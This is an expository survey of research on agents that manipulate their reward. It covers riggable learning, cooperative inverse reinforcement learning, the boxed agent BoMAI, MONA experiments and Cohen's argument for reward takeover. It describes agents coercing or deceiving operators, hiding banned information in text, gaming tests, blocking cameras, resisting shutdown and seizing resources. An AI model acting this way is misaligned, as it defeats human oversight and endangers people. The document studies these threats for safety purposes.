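Riggable processes have a further problem. Suppose becoming a banker brings the child a reward of 10 and becoming a doctor brings 1. The mother will answer "banker" and the father "doctor", but asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 under either reward function.

| Choice | Banker function | Doctor function | Function learned | Value to the child |
|---|---|---|---|---|
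| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | Banker | 9 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | Doctor | 1 |

The child asks the mother, even though asking the father is better by both functions, because it compares 9 on one scale with 1 on another. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never gives up reward in this way. They also prove that the reward functions of any riggable process can be relabelled so that the best policy is certain to be worse than another by every candidate function. A riggable process may therefore avoid the problem with its actual reward functions, but its structure does not guarantee this.

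They also trained agents on a four-by-three grid. The father stands one square west of the starting point and the mother two squares east. Money to the north is worth 10 under the banker function, and a stethoscope to the south is worth 1 under the doctor function. Each step costs 0.1, and picking up either object ends the episode. The first parent the standard agent visits determines its reward function. Until then, the agent gives each function a probability of one half. The counterfactual agent instead maximizes the reward function it would have learned by walking straight to the mother.

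| Expected answers | Standard agent | Its own estimate | Correct reward | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father and does what he says | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The parents agree, either answer equally likely | Asks the father and does what he says | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

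In the first row, the standard agent makes a pointless trip. It can predict the mother's answer, but its learning process counts only answers it has received. In the second row, it can predict that either parent would answer "doctor", so it avoids them both.

The third row is weaker evidence, because Armstrong and colleagues define the correct function as the one the mother names. If the father's answer were correct instead, the standard agent would earn 5.2 and the counterfactual agent only 2.25. The second row does not depend on this choice, since both parents give the same answer.

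### Learning a fact is not enough

An uninfluenceable process may still learn the wrong thing. *Learning and manipulating learning*, a post that introduces the paper, describes an AI that wants to know whether people prefer cake or death. It can ask two guards, one of whom always lies. If it asks one at random and believes him, it is learning properly, even though it may have asked the liar, because his answer rules out half the possibilities.

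A more careful procedure is to find out which guard is honest and then adopt his answer, but this is also riggable. If the AI expects the honest guard to say "cake", and "death" would be easier to bring about, it can stop investigating just before it is certain. It could also use the delay to force the honest guard to say "death".

A reader's comment on the post raises a different objection. Suppose the reward function counts how often a human teacher smiles, and nothing can ever change this function. The learning process is unriggable, but the agent has a strong incentive to drug the teacher. The condition keeps the agent from influencing the choice of reward function, but not from manipulating a person whose state the function measures. It would therefore not have prevented such manipulation under Hibbard's first proposal, which rewarded signs of happiness.

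### Direct learning

One way to make learning uninfluenceable is to treat the intended reward function as fixed but unknown, and everything the person does as evidence about it. Everitt and colleagues call this direct learning. The best-known version is in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016).

Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that a person acts efficiently and infers her reward function from her behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out two flaws. A robot that copies the reward function of someone who wants coffee would want coffee for itself, when it should want that person to have it. Making coffee efficiently is also a poor way to teach a robot to make it, because the robot never sees where the spare beans are or what to do when something goes wrong.

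"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" describes a game between a human and a robot. A parameter θ determines the reward function R(s, a<sup>H</sup>, a<sup>R</sup>; θ), which depends on the state and on both players' actions. Only the human knows θ, but both players receive the same reward. The human therefore has a reason to teach the robot about θ, and the robot has a reason to learn, without anyone programming either goal.

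"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" gives an example in which a human first makes two items, which may be paperclips, staples or one of each. A robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.49 and the robot initially considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. If she acts as though she were alone, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot concludes that she prefers staples and makes 90 more, for a total of 46.92. If she makes one of each, and both understand this to mean that she has no strong preference, the robot makes 50 of each and the total is 51. Her own two items are worth 0.02 less in this case, but the information they give the robot raises the total by about 4.

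The robot in this game observes no reward that it could seize. Coercing the operator into praising it changes neither θ nor the value of what it has done. Because it holds a single consistent set of beliefs, it also cannot expect any action to shift its estimate of θ in a chosen direction.

Solving such games takes a lot of computation. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reduce the problem to planning by a single agent under uncertainty, but the number of actions to consider still grows exponentially with the number of possible reward parameters. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, remove this exponential factor and do not need to assume that the human is rational. *AssistanceZero* (2025) applies the approach in an environment with about 10<sup>400</sup> possible reward parameters.

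### A model of human error that data cannot correct

To learn from the operator's behaviour, the robot needs to know how likely she is to take each action for each value of θ. Everitt and colleagues warn that the robot cannot learn these probabilities from data, because it never observes θ or the true rewards. The designer has to supply them. A common choice is Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its value to the operator.

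Suppose the operator wants either the kitchen or the garden done, and values the right answer at 1 and the wrong one at 0. Under the Boltzmann rule, she gives the right answer about 73% of the time, so each answer multiplies the odds in favor of that option by about 2.7. Suppose the robot has accidentally frightened her, and she answers "kitchen" five times because she thinks it wants to hear that. If it treats the answers as independent evidence, it becomes more than 99% certain that she wants the kitchen done. The robot did not plan to influence her, but its later observations may never reveal the mistake. Everitt and colleagues note that the Boltzmann rule does not cover data the agent has tampered with, since a person under such influence may not act rationally in this sense.

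The robot may also have a reason to alter the person even if it understands her fairly well. *Pascal's mugging in reward learning* considers an AI that could operate on someone's brain and make her follow any policy it likes. The sensible explanation of her behaviour after surgery is that the surgery overrode her wishes. But her behaviour also fits a reward function under which she is rational throughout and had always wanted these things if she had surgery. A Bayesian agent gives this reward function some small probability ε. Let Ω be the value the AI could achieve under it by operating. Roughly, surgery is worthwhile if εΩ exceeds the value of serving her ordinary wishes.

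In the operator example, honest work over 1,000 steps is worth 700. If ε is one in a million, Ω must exceed 700 million for the robot to operate. If no candidate function can give more than 1 per step, Ω is at most 1,000, so ε would have to exceed 0.7. The risk therefore depends on which reward functions the designer allows. The post suggests putting them all on a common scale, but does not settle whether this always works.

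### Counterfactual learning

The second approach does not need a model of human error. Armstrong and colleagues explain it using a reward function written in an envelope. If a designer tells an agent to maximise the function that someone wrote there an hour ago, the agent cannot influence it. If she tells it to maximise whatever function the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write its own. But she could instead specify the function that the envelope would have contained in an hour if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still write in the envelope, but it learns nothing about that function from what it writes.

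The general method uses a fixed safe policy to turn any learning process, even a riggable one, into an uninfluenceable one. For each possible environment, the agent works out which histories the safe policy would have produced and which reward functions the original process would have learned from them. It then pursues those reward functions using a policy of its own choosing. That policy can't influence the reward functions because the environment and the safe policy determine them.

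Suppose the safe policy is to stay in the charging dock for a day while the operator writes instructions. A robot gains nothing by coercing her, because threats do not change what she would have written with the robot in its dock. If her instructions come from stable causes that work the same way in the actual and imagined cases, as Everitt and colleagues require, the robot can learn from experience to predict what she would have written.

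Hibbard's three-argument utility function let people as they are now judge the future, so it needed no imagined history. Counterfactual learning can include what people would have come to think later, but the designer must choose a safe policy, one that lets people say what they want without influencing them. The designer must also define the learning process in terms the agent can apply. Armstrong and colleagues observe that if the process is "asking a parent", somebody has to define "asking" and "parent".

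### What the agent still wants from the person

Everitt and colleagues use their causal diagrams to show which incentives remain. Claim 4 is that the only instrumental goal a direct-learning agent may have for the data people give it is to make those data more informative about the intended reward function. Claim 5 is that a counterfactual agent's only instrumental goal for its actual reward function is to make it more informative about the counterfactual one. Both claims rely on versions of the three assumptions behind planning with the present reward function, and a human reward-giver is unlikely to satisfy those assumptions completely.

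These claims are weaker than the claim for an agent that ignores later changes, because an agent that learns its reward function may still have an incentive to seek more information. This incentive is usually desirable, but Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent might forcibly interrogate the user to get the information.

Suppose the robot has 100 steps left and two equally likely tasks. The right task earns 0.7 per step and the wrong one earns nothing. The operator will be back in 40 steps. If the robot guesses until then and asks her when she returns, it expects 14 from guessing and 42 from the remaining steps, for a total of 56. If it breaks into her office and forces a truthful answer out of her in 5 steps, it expects 66.5. It will wait only if it expects the intended reward function to penalize the break-in by more than 10.5.

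The agent may also ignore real corrections. A direct learner disregards a correction that it considers uninformative. This is right when the correction is a mistake, but the agent's model of the person may be wrong instead. A counterfactual learner may disregard any correction that the person would not have made under the safe policy. Suppose a robot leaves its dock and breaks a vase, and the operator tells it to stay out of the living room. The robot may ignore her, because she would have had no reason to say so if it had stayed in its dock.

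Everitt and colleagues suggest combining uninfluenceable learning with an agent that ignores future changes to its own learning process. Such an agent plans for corrections it expects, but has no reason to stop the user from replacing that process if it causes trouble. Armstrong and colleagues are less optimistic about keeping both advantages. They expect that any process people can modify while it runs will be riggable, so designers have to settle a great deal in advance.

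### People whose preferences change

Direct learning assumes that there is one intended function to find. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) relaxes this assumption by letting the human's preferences differ from one round to the next, but it fixes the whole sequence before the game begins. This fits an operator whose tastes change with age, but not one whom the robot persuades to adopt new tastes.

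*Optimisation in manipulating humans* considers how to detect when an AI has given people preferences that are easy to satisfy. An AI that turns people into fanatics for one goal would choose a different goal if its own reward function were slightly different, so a result that is very sensitive to that function could be a warning sign. But the AI could instead make people agree to anything it suggests. This would be useful to an AI with almost any reward function, so the test would miss it.

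Micah Carroll and colleagues model such influence in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man who does not want to see them. He rates the first one −100, but it turns him into a believer, and he rates each later one +100. If the system adds up his ratings as he gives them, its total is positive from the third step onward. A system that uses only his initial ratings shows him no conspiracy theories, but if he starts out as a believer, it keeps him one and draws him back whenever he changes his mind.

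One of their eight objectives closely resembles counterfactual learning. It scores each step by the reward function the person would have had at that time if the system had done nothing. Bob would not have become a believer on his own, so the system does not show him the theories. The objective fails in another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy, but he would never pursue it without encouragement. Once he became a poet, he would hate it. Without the system he would have kept his ambition, so the system pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, although he then rates each step −10.

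Carroll and colleagues also propose accepting a policy only if it scores at least as well as doing nothing under every reward function the person could come to have. Under this rule, the system can teach or persuade someone when all her possible selves would approve. In Bob's case, the only acceptable policy is to do nothing, and Carroll and colleagues expect the same in many other settings.

They concede that "doing nothing" is hard to define in practice, and that choosing a safe policy poses the same problem. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds a further difficulty. It argues that people construct their preferences through interaction and do not merely reveal them. If so, an operator may end up wanting different things depending on whether her robot spends a year in its dock or answering her questions, and the designer has to decide which of those preferences the robot should serve.

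## A short-sighted agent sealed in a room with its operator

Most of the designs since Dewey's protect the operator by changing what the agent maximises. A designer can instead keep the human-supplied reward and limit what the agent could gain by influencing the world. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* proposes such an agent, called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), and *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) extends the analysis. Like AIXI, BoMAI maximises reward from a human, but it counts only the reward in its current episode, which it spends in a sealed room with its operator.

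### The room and the episode

BoMAI's actions are short texts that appear on a screen. The operator reads them and enters her own text and a reward between 0 and 1. She is there because nobody knows how to write a program that rewards good arguments or promising research plans. Cohen and colleagues do not regard her presence as a safety measure.

The room has one door. If the operator presses the button to open it, the episode ends before the door opens, and the agent receives a reward of 0 for every remaining step. If she doesn't press it, the episode ends at a time limit. The next episode begins only when an operator starts it, and the door then locks again.

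Cohen and colleagues also sketch how to build such a room. The operator sits in a glass box inside layers of near-vacuum and concrete, with a metal cage to block radio signals. She can see the screen but cannot reach the computer's hardware, and she types by blocking laser beams. If the pressure in the vacuum rises, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the whole structure. The researchers think a nation or a large company could afford to build the room, and that the operator would be in much less danger than a coal miner or an astronaut.

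BoMAI can affect the outside world only through what the operator does after she leaves the room. By then the episode is over and she has given all its rewards, so nothing that happens outside can increase the sum the agent maximises. In a causal diagram, no directed path runs from an action through the outside world to a reward in the same episode. Cohen and colleagues call an agent *unambitious* if it has no such reason to influence the outside world.

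The argument depends on both the room and the short horizon. Without the room, an agent could message someone outside who interferes with its reward before the episode ends. With a long horizon, it could persuade the operator to carry out a plan that increases its reward in later episodes. The steeply discounted AIXI that Yudkowsky remembered also had a short horizon, but the end of that horizon was not tied to a door opening.

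### What experience cannot teach the agent

This reasoning describes the real room, but BoMAI has to learn how the room works. Like AIXI, it considers a vast class of candidate programs, here called world-models. At the start of each episode, it picks the most probable one and plans with that, rather than averaging over them. If this model wrongly predicts that outside events can affect the episode's reward, the agent has a reason to influence them.

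Experience corrects many errors of this kind, but it may never correct one about what counts as the reward. When the operator enters a reward, the computer stores it in memory. One world-model may treat the reward as the number she enters, and another as the number the memory holds later. Both make the same predictions as long as nobody has tampered with the memory. But under the second model, the agent could gain by tricking the operator into starting a process outside the room that eventually changes the stored number. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a favourable causal diagram does not guarantee that the agent in it will behave well.

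Their solution is a prior that penalises memory. Each world-model runs in two phases. During an episode, it must compute observations and rewards with only ℓ cells of working memory. Between episodes, it has unlimited memory but cannot output anything. Its prior weight is proportional to β<sup>ℓ</sup>, where β is between 0 and 1. The 2021 version also counts the program's internal states as memory.

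A model can save memory by leaving the outside world unchanged during an episode and updating it afterwards. But a model in which the reward depends on what the agent causes outside has to compute those events before it outputs the reward, which should take more memory cells. With β = 1/2, needing 30 extra cells reduces a model's weight to about a billionth of what it would otherwise be.

### Leaving exploration to a mentor

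BoMAI also needs varied experience, but trial and error can be disastrous in a world where some mistakes are permanent. It therefore leaves exploration to a human mentor, who is a different person from the operator. In an exploratory episode, the mentor chooses every action. The probability that episode i is exploratory is

$$p_i=\min\{1,\;\eta\cdot IG_i\},$$

where IG<sub>i</sub> is the information the agent expects to gain from such an episode, about both the world and the mentor's policy, and η is a constant that the designer chooses. The knowledge-seeking agent KL-KSA maximises a similar quantity, whereas BoMAI uses it only to decide when to ask for help.

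The theorems about BoMAI's performance assume that its prior gives some weight to the true environment and to the mentor's true policy. The first is that the expected sum of p<sub>i</sub>² over all episodes is finite, where p<sub>i</sub> is the probability that the agent asks the mentor in episode i. The agent starts with finite uncertainty, so it has only a finite amount to learn, and p<sub>i</sub> falls to zero.

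The total number of requests may still grow without limit. For example, a probability of 1/i in episode i would satisfy the theorem. The mentor would then act in about 10 of the first 10,000 episodes, but the requests would never stop. Cohen and colleagues suggest that one mentor could serve many copies of the agent, or that people could dismiss the mentor once they are satisfied, though further improvement would then no longer be guaranteed.

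A second theorem states that, in the limit, BoMAI's expected reward per episode is at least as high as the mentor's. The agent learns to predict the results of both its own policy and the mentor's, so it would notice if copying the mentor were better. Cohen and colleagues expect it to do far better than the mentor, since people learn only a fraction of what they could from their observations. For example, an agent with enough data about cancer might propose treatments the mentor would never have thought of. This is speculation, and the theorem does not guarantee it.

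### Unambitious in the limit

The safety theorem concerns *benign* world-models, in which the reward does not depend on outside events that the agent causes during the episode. It states that, as β approaches 0, the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only benign models approaches 1. The proof has three steps:

1. The model that BoMAI chooses eventually predicts the results of its own policy as accurately as anyone might require.
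2. By assumption, any model that is this accurate but not benign needs more memory during the episode than the true model.
3. If β is small enough, BoMAI will very probably stop choosing models that need more memory than the true one.

The third step is probabilistic because a false model can predict better than the true one by luck. According to the proof, if the true model has more than 100 times the combined prior weight of all the models that use more memory than it does, the chance that BoMAI keeps returning to one of those models is below 1%.

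The designer cannot calculate how small β has to be, because the answer depends on the true model, which she does not know. Making β very small also raises the theorem's upper limit on the mentor's involvement, which is inversely proportional to the prior weight of the true model. If that model needs 1,000 more cells than the smallest one, halving β reduces its weight by a factor of roughly 2<sup>1000</sup> and raises the limit by the same factor.

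The second step, the assumption about memory, seems plausible because a model of the room and the outside world has more to track than a model of the room alone. To examine it, Cohen and colleagues reviewed existing agents on a public leaderboard for OpenAI Gym, a collection of simulated control tasks. For each task, they picked the agent with the smallest neural network among those that scored above the median. They measured memory by the width of the network's widest hidden layer, and the size of the environment by the number of variables that describe its state.

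| Task | State variables | Network width |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 3 | 8 |
| Cartpole | 4 | 24 |
| Acrobot | 6 | 64 |
| Lunar Lander | 8 | 64 |
| Ant | 11 | 110 |
| Bipedal Walker | 24 | 400 |
| Bipedal Walker, hardcore version | 24 | 1,600 |

Across the ten tasks, larger environments generally went with wider networks. But the two walking tasks have the same number of variables, and their networks differ fourfold in width, so difficulty matters as well as size. Some of the networks estimate the value of actions and do not predict the environment. Cohen and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and suggest that comparing an environment with a larger one that contains it would be a more relevant test.

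The theorem also does not specify when the agent becomes unambitious. Cohen and colleagues offer only an informal argument about the time before that. The agent should soon learn that it gets no more reward once the door opens, especially if the mentor demonstrates this. It should learn this well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans. This seems reasonable, but they do not prove it.

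### What the operator still faces

Suppose the robot in the operator example can only send text, and each episode lasts 20 steps. Honest work is worth 14. Coercion that takes 10 steps is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the robot does not attempt it. But if the robot could persuade the operator in 2 steps, with the same 90% chance of success, persuasion would be worth 0.9 × 18 = 16.2. At that success rate, any manipulation that takes 4 steps or fewer is worth more than honest work.

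The 2-step persuasion stops being worthwhile for the agent when the episode has fewer than 9 steps. But no episode is short enough to deter the agent from sending a message that works immediately, and steep discounting has the same limit.

The short horizon does prevent slow schemes. The robot described earlier had a reason to work honestly for 100 steps, because the operator's trust would make coercion more likely to succeed. BoMAI has no reason to build trust for later episodes, but if the operator comes to trust it anyway in one episode, it can take advantage of that trust in a later one.

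The operator can punish manipulation by opening the door, because the agent then loses the rest of its reward. For the same reason, the agent gains by persuading her to stay until the time limit.

Cohen and colleagues accept that BoMAI has an incentive to give convincing answers, which are correct only to the extent that the operator can recognise mistakes. They do not consider this kind of deception dangerous, because people can find the fault and try again. They suggest that a team could ask for a proposal in one episode and the best argument against it in the next, and become better judges with practice. But a flawed drug or computer program could do harm outside the room before anyone discovers the flaw, and BoMAI would have no reason to prevent that harm, though it would gain nothing from it.

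They take blackmail more seriously. The agent could threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gives it a high reward, and it would have no reason to call off the damage afterwards. They answer that the agent can act outside only through her, so she could make any threat empty by doing nothing when she leaves. They also doubt that threatening a worldwide catastrophe would be the agent's most credible option. But doing nothing includes not using the answer she went in for. This defence also doesn't protect against flattery or a well-made false argument, which don't depend on anything happening outside.

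Two variants try to make the agent's answers correct as well as convincing. One puts two agents in the room to debate a yes-or-no question. The operator's verdict decides which agent gets the reward, and both lose if the door opens early. The hope is that an intelligent opponent will usually refute false arguments.

In the other variant, the operator ends each episode by stating how likely she thinks some event is, instead of giving a reward. The agent aims for her forecasts to be accurate. When she gives an event a probability of 0.9, the agent scores log 0.9 (about −0.1) if it happens and log 0.1 (about −2.3) if it doesn't. The agent predicts which events will happen as though its actions had no effect on them, so it does not try to make her forecasts come true. Outside the room, it would still have an incentive to gain power and replace her with a better forecaster.

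### Tasks that outlast an episode

BoMAI's design limits its usefulness considerably. Its work has to be text that a person in a sealed room can judge before the episode ends. The agent remembers earlier episodes, so a long project could continue from one to the next. But it has no reason to prepare in one episode for reward in a later one, unless the operator rewards the preparation itself. Like AIXI, it also requires far too much computation to build.

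To reward groundwork, the operator has to judge how an action will be useful later. Approval-directed agents, which Paul Christiano proposed in 2014, rely entirely on such judgements. In the operator example, such an agent would start a 10-step job because the operator approves of the first step. The operator supplies the foresight, so the agent can do long tasks without planning for its own future reward.

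*MONA*, by Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, turns this idea into a training method. The agent maximises only its immediate reward plus the overseer's approval. Later states and rewards are not part of its objective when it chooses an action, so it has no incentive to control them. According to the paper's theorem, however, it still has an incentive to control the present approval, for example by making the overseer believe that the action will turn out well.

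MONA needs no sealed room, since each step is so short that the agent has little time to affect its reward through the outside world. But if a single step lets the agent run a large program, it may be able to do serious damage before anyone rates the step. The researchers advise designers to keep steps well below the size that could be unacceptably dangerous, but admit that nobody knows what that size is for a strongly superhuman agent.

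### Three tests with trained agents

The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In each of the two settings that used a language model as the agent (Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash), both methods received the same feedback.

In the first, the agent wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then earned reward for writing code that passed them. Another model checked whether each test was correct, but not whether the tests covered the problem. With ordinary training, the agent learned to write correct but very simple tests that poor code could pass. Its observed reward was high, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. Over ten runs of each method, the agent trained with MONA had a lower observed reward but wrote better code.

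The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. They acknowledge that the instruction probably affected how it explored and learned.

In the second setting, the agent summarised a loan application, then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. A monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality. The researchers built the data so that the correct decision matched the applicant's finances in 70% of cases and the applicant's nationality in all of them. The ordinary agent scored higher than is possible without using nationality, although its summaries almost never triggered the monitor. It had learned to describe the same finances more negatively when the applicant was English than when she was Welsh. When the researchers swapped only the nationalities, its performance fell sharply. The agent trained with MONA scored about as well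 as possible without using nationality, and the swap did not affect its performance.

The third setting was a grid based on one of Armstrong's. An agent earned 1 for each box it pushed into a hole and lost 0.01 per step, and a camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. The designers wanted one box in the hole. An agent that planned far ahead blocked the camera with one box, pushed in the other, and then pushed in the first. The MONA agent pushed in a single box. Its approval came from a policy that did not cheat, and when the researchers added noise to this approval, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task well. Even with a lot of noise, some horizons were long enough for the agent to do the task but not to plan blocking the camera and pushing in both boxes.

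The researchers designed these small environments to make cheating over several steps possible, so the results show that the method can work, but not how often it would be needed. In one run of the loan experiment, they accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty, which rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality, but the agent still hid the information in its wording. They suspect that the model already tended not to mention nationality before training, so the monitor may not have taught it to avoid doing so.

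### Approval that depends on results

In another experiment that bears on how an operator should judge, the researchers gave each loan summary to a frozen copy of the decision-making model and used the result as approval, instead of asking for an opinion of the summary. The agent could no longer coordinate with its later self, but it learned to influence the frozen model through the tone of the summary, and nationality affected the decisions again.

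The overseer must therefore judge a plan by how good it looks in advance, not by how it turns out. The safest method in *MONA* is for her to imagine completing the task herself and approve only actions that would help her do it. *MONA* favors a less restrictive method, in which she estimates how useful an action will be if the agent continues the task. If she relies on a prediction market instead, traders might notice the hidden signal in a loan summary, correctly forecast a high reward, and lead her to approve the summary. If she waits for the final result and rewards each action accordingly, she recreates ordinary reinforcement learning.

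An agent that cannot learn from results cannot discover strategies whose value the overseer fails to see. The MONA paper gives the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game of Go against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but proved brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would probably never have learned it. The method can still improve on its teacher. If approval equals the reward that an expert would go on to collect after each action, the agent earns at least as much as the expert. This resembles BoMAI's guarantee, but it holds immediately if the approval is exact and the optimisation is perfect.

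MONA is also not guaranteed to avoid every multi-step scheme. An agent may take the first step by accident, because it earns approval for some other reason, and then find that the second step is rewarded immediately. The researchers think this is much less dangerous than deliberate planning. They recommend closer monitoring rather than MONA for present systems, and intend MONA for agents whose strategies people can no longer evaluate.

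In the operator example, BoMAI would attempt a two-step persuasion in a 20-step episode. MONA would remove the incentive to do this, as long as the operator gives the first step a low rating, but the agent would still have an incentive to send a message that persuades the operator in a single step. Similarly, in the programming test, the agent could still cheat in one step by writing code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer.

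## The argument that advanced agents will intervene in their reward

BoMAI's designers saw that an agent can be wrong about what its reward is. The reward could be the number the operator enters or the number later held in the computer's memory, and the agent's ordinary experience is consistent with both. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) uses this ambiguity to argue more generally that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably take control of the process that delivers its reward, with catastrophic results for people. Wyeth and Hutter rely on this argument when they write that AIXI would seek power to its creators' detriment.

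### The magic box and the camera

Cohen and Hutter describe a magic box in *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, a short article for general readers in The Conversation. The box displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1, so the example sets aside the common worry that designers will reward the wrong thing. A camera films the display, and the agent receives the number as its reward. The agent has to learn which actions raise that number.

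In a 2023 interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen says he has seen no convincing way to turn a verbal instruction to make the world better into a program that chooses actions accordingly, though he does not call it impossible. Without such a program, the designer has to convey what they care about to the agent through a physical signal.

As long as nothing has come between the box and the camera, two hypotheses explain every reward the agent has received. The box hypothesis is that reward equals the number on the box, and the camera hypothesis is that it equals the number the camera records. Cohen calls the box hypothesis distal, because it places the source of reward far from the agent's own computation, and the camera hypothesis proximal.

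The agent can test these hypotheses by holding a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the camera. Suppose the box shows 0.6 and the paper says 1. The agent receives 1, so the box hypothesis is false. The test could not have come out the other way, because every number the agent receives comes through the camera. Cohen and colleagues argue more generally that if people send a large reward because something in the world satisfies them, the agent may conclude that they were satisfied by sending the reward, and no observation can refute this.

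An agent that kept believing the box hypothesis would improve the world, because the box measures how good the world is. Cohen grants that even this agent might seek power to ensure that result.

### What the test is worth

An invented example shows when a planning agent would bother with the paper. Suppose useful work earns 0.7 a step, and the agent gives the camera hypothesis a probability of p. The test takes one step, which earns nothing if the box hypothesis is true. If the camera hypothesis is true, the agent can leave a paper that says 1 in place and receive 1 a step from then on. With m steps left, the test changes its expected total by

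$$0.3\,p\,m-0.7\,(1-p).$$

At p = 1/2, the test is worthwhile with only 3 steps left. At p = 1%, more than 231 steps must be left, and at one in a million, about 2.3 million. Under AIXI's universal prior, each extra bit in a program halves its weight, so doubling the number of steps left offsets one extra bit in the camera hypothesis. With 1,000 steps left, the agent skips the test only if the camera hypothesis is at least 9 bits longer than the box hypothesis. With a million steps left, the difference must be at least 19 bits.

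This calculation leaves out people's reactions. Suppose they might notice the paper and immediately switch the agent off for good. With 1,000 steps left and p = 1/2, the test is still worthwhile if the chance of a shutdown is below about 18%. At p = 1%, that chance must be below about 0.3%.

### Six assumptions

In the interview, Cohen breaks the argument into six assumptions. Assumptions 1 to 4 lead to interference with the reward, and 5 and 6 make that interference dangerous to people.

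1. The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would. Cohen imagines an agent that plays a series of video games, 50 rounds of each, and has to work out early in each game what earns points. The assumption fails if trained habits are enough for the job, which he thinks possible for some narrow tasks.
2. The agent plans rationally under uncertainty and takes the value of information into account. This fails if designers deliberately build an agent that plans differently. Cohen has designed one himself, but expects ordinary progress to produce agents that satisfy the assumption.
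3. The agent does not start out regarding the camera hypothesis as far less plausible than the box hypothesis. This fails if the camera hypothesis is much more complicated.
4. The test costs little. This fails if the agent has a short horizon, because the test then uses up more of the time that counts. It also fails if no available action could separate the hypotheses.
5. Some course of action would give the agent enough power to secure its reward. This fails if the agent's actions cannot have such effects, as Cohen intends with BoMAI's sealed room.
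6. A sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat a less capable opponent if winning is possible. This fails if luck, numbers or a head start can decide the contest against the more intelligent side.

Cohen gives a chess program as an example where assumption 3 fails. "I get reward for winning" is a short hypothesis, while the alternative has to describe a planet with a computer that someone could interfere with. Even if the program considered the alternative, it could hardly test it by making chess moves.

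A robot that works among people has to understand cameras and computers anyway, so including them in a hypothesis adds little to its length. If the robot also sees the world through the camera that delivers its reward, it already has to predict the camera's images. The camera hypothesis might then be the shorter of the two.

One of the interviewers suggests covering the camera a few times during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replies that the agent also has to receive that message somehow, such as through a button. The camera hypothesis then becomes "reward is what the camera sees, unless someone presses the button", which is longer but still fits what the agent has observed. He thinks designers might be able to add enough complications to make the agent ignore the camera hypothesis, and would like someone to study this. In the example above, 9 extra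 bits would be enough for an agent with 1,000 steps left, but the designers would need another bit each time the horizon doubled.

### From the camera to the world's energy

The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* gives the example of an agent that receives reward when its camera detects a smile. The agent glues a photograph of a smiling person to the camera and may then eliminate anyone who might remove it. Covering the camera harms nobody in itself, but people who saw it would switch the agent off. An agent that plans far ahead therefore gains from covering the camera only if it also stops those people.

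Cohen's interviewers ask why such an agent would not just rewrite its own memory, which sounds far easier than taking over the world. He answers that setting a memory cell to its maximum does not help if people shut the computer down the next day, so the agent would have to gain control in either case. Once its reward was nearly secure, it would also have reason not to experiment on its own hardware.

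Cohen and Hutter explain in The Conversation that more energy can always reduce the risk that asteroids, cosmic rays or people will damage the camera. People need some of that energy to grow food. Cohen points out that saving energy has no value to the agent in itself, so it will choose any plan that raises its chance of permanent maximal reward, even if only from 1 − 10<sup>−6</sup> to 1 − 10<sup>−7</sup>. According to Futurism's *We're Doomed*, he said that he would be extremely uncertain about the outcome if resources were infinite, but that finite resources make competition unavoidable.

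An agent that interferes with its reward is likely to resist shutdown as well if it maximises reward over a long horizon. In the operator example, a small risk of shutdown was the robot's main reason to coerce the operator.

The conclusion that the agent would use all the world's energy requires a strong form of assumptions 5 and 6, in which the agent can win at almost no risk. Suppose the agent expects a reward of 1 at each of a million steps, with a one-in-a-million chance of losing everything at the start. Better defences that cut this chance to one in ten million would add only about 0.9 to its expected total reward. Seizing the energy for those defences therefore benefits the agent only if doing so adds less than about nine in ten million to the risk. If people could still fight back, it might be safer to leave them their farms, but if they were helpless, the agent would take the farms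 for even this tiny gain.

The argument also requires a long horizon. With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent's whole future is worth at most 100 steps of full reward, and a comet that strikes after 10,000 steps is irrelevant to its choice. Cohen accepts that an agent would not intervene in its reward if it were short-sighted enough. But he warns that an agent with a one-hour horizon may be able to stop the clock that ends the hour, so the designer has to consider how long stopping the clock would take.

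The argument also implies that the agent will behave well until it can take control. Cohen doubts that somewhat weaker agents would cause smaller disasters of the same kind, because people would switch them off for anything that looked bad. The robot that works honestly for 100 steps before coercing its operator also behaves this way. Good behaviour by an agent that cannot yet take control is therefore weak evidence about what it would do once it could, which makes the argument hard to test on existing systems.

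### Guards that want reward too

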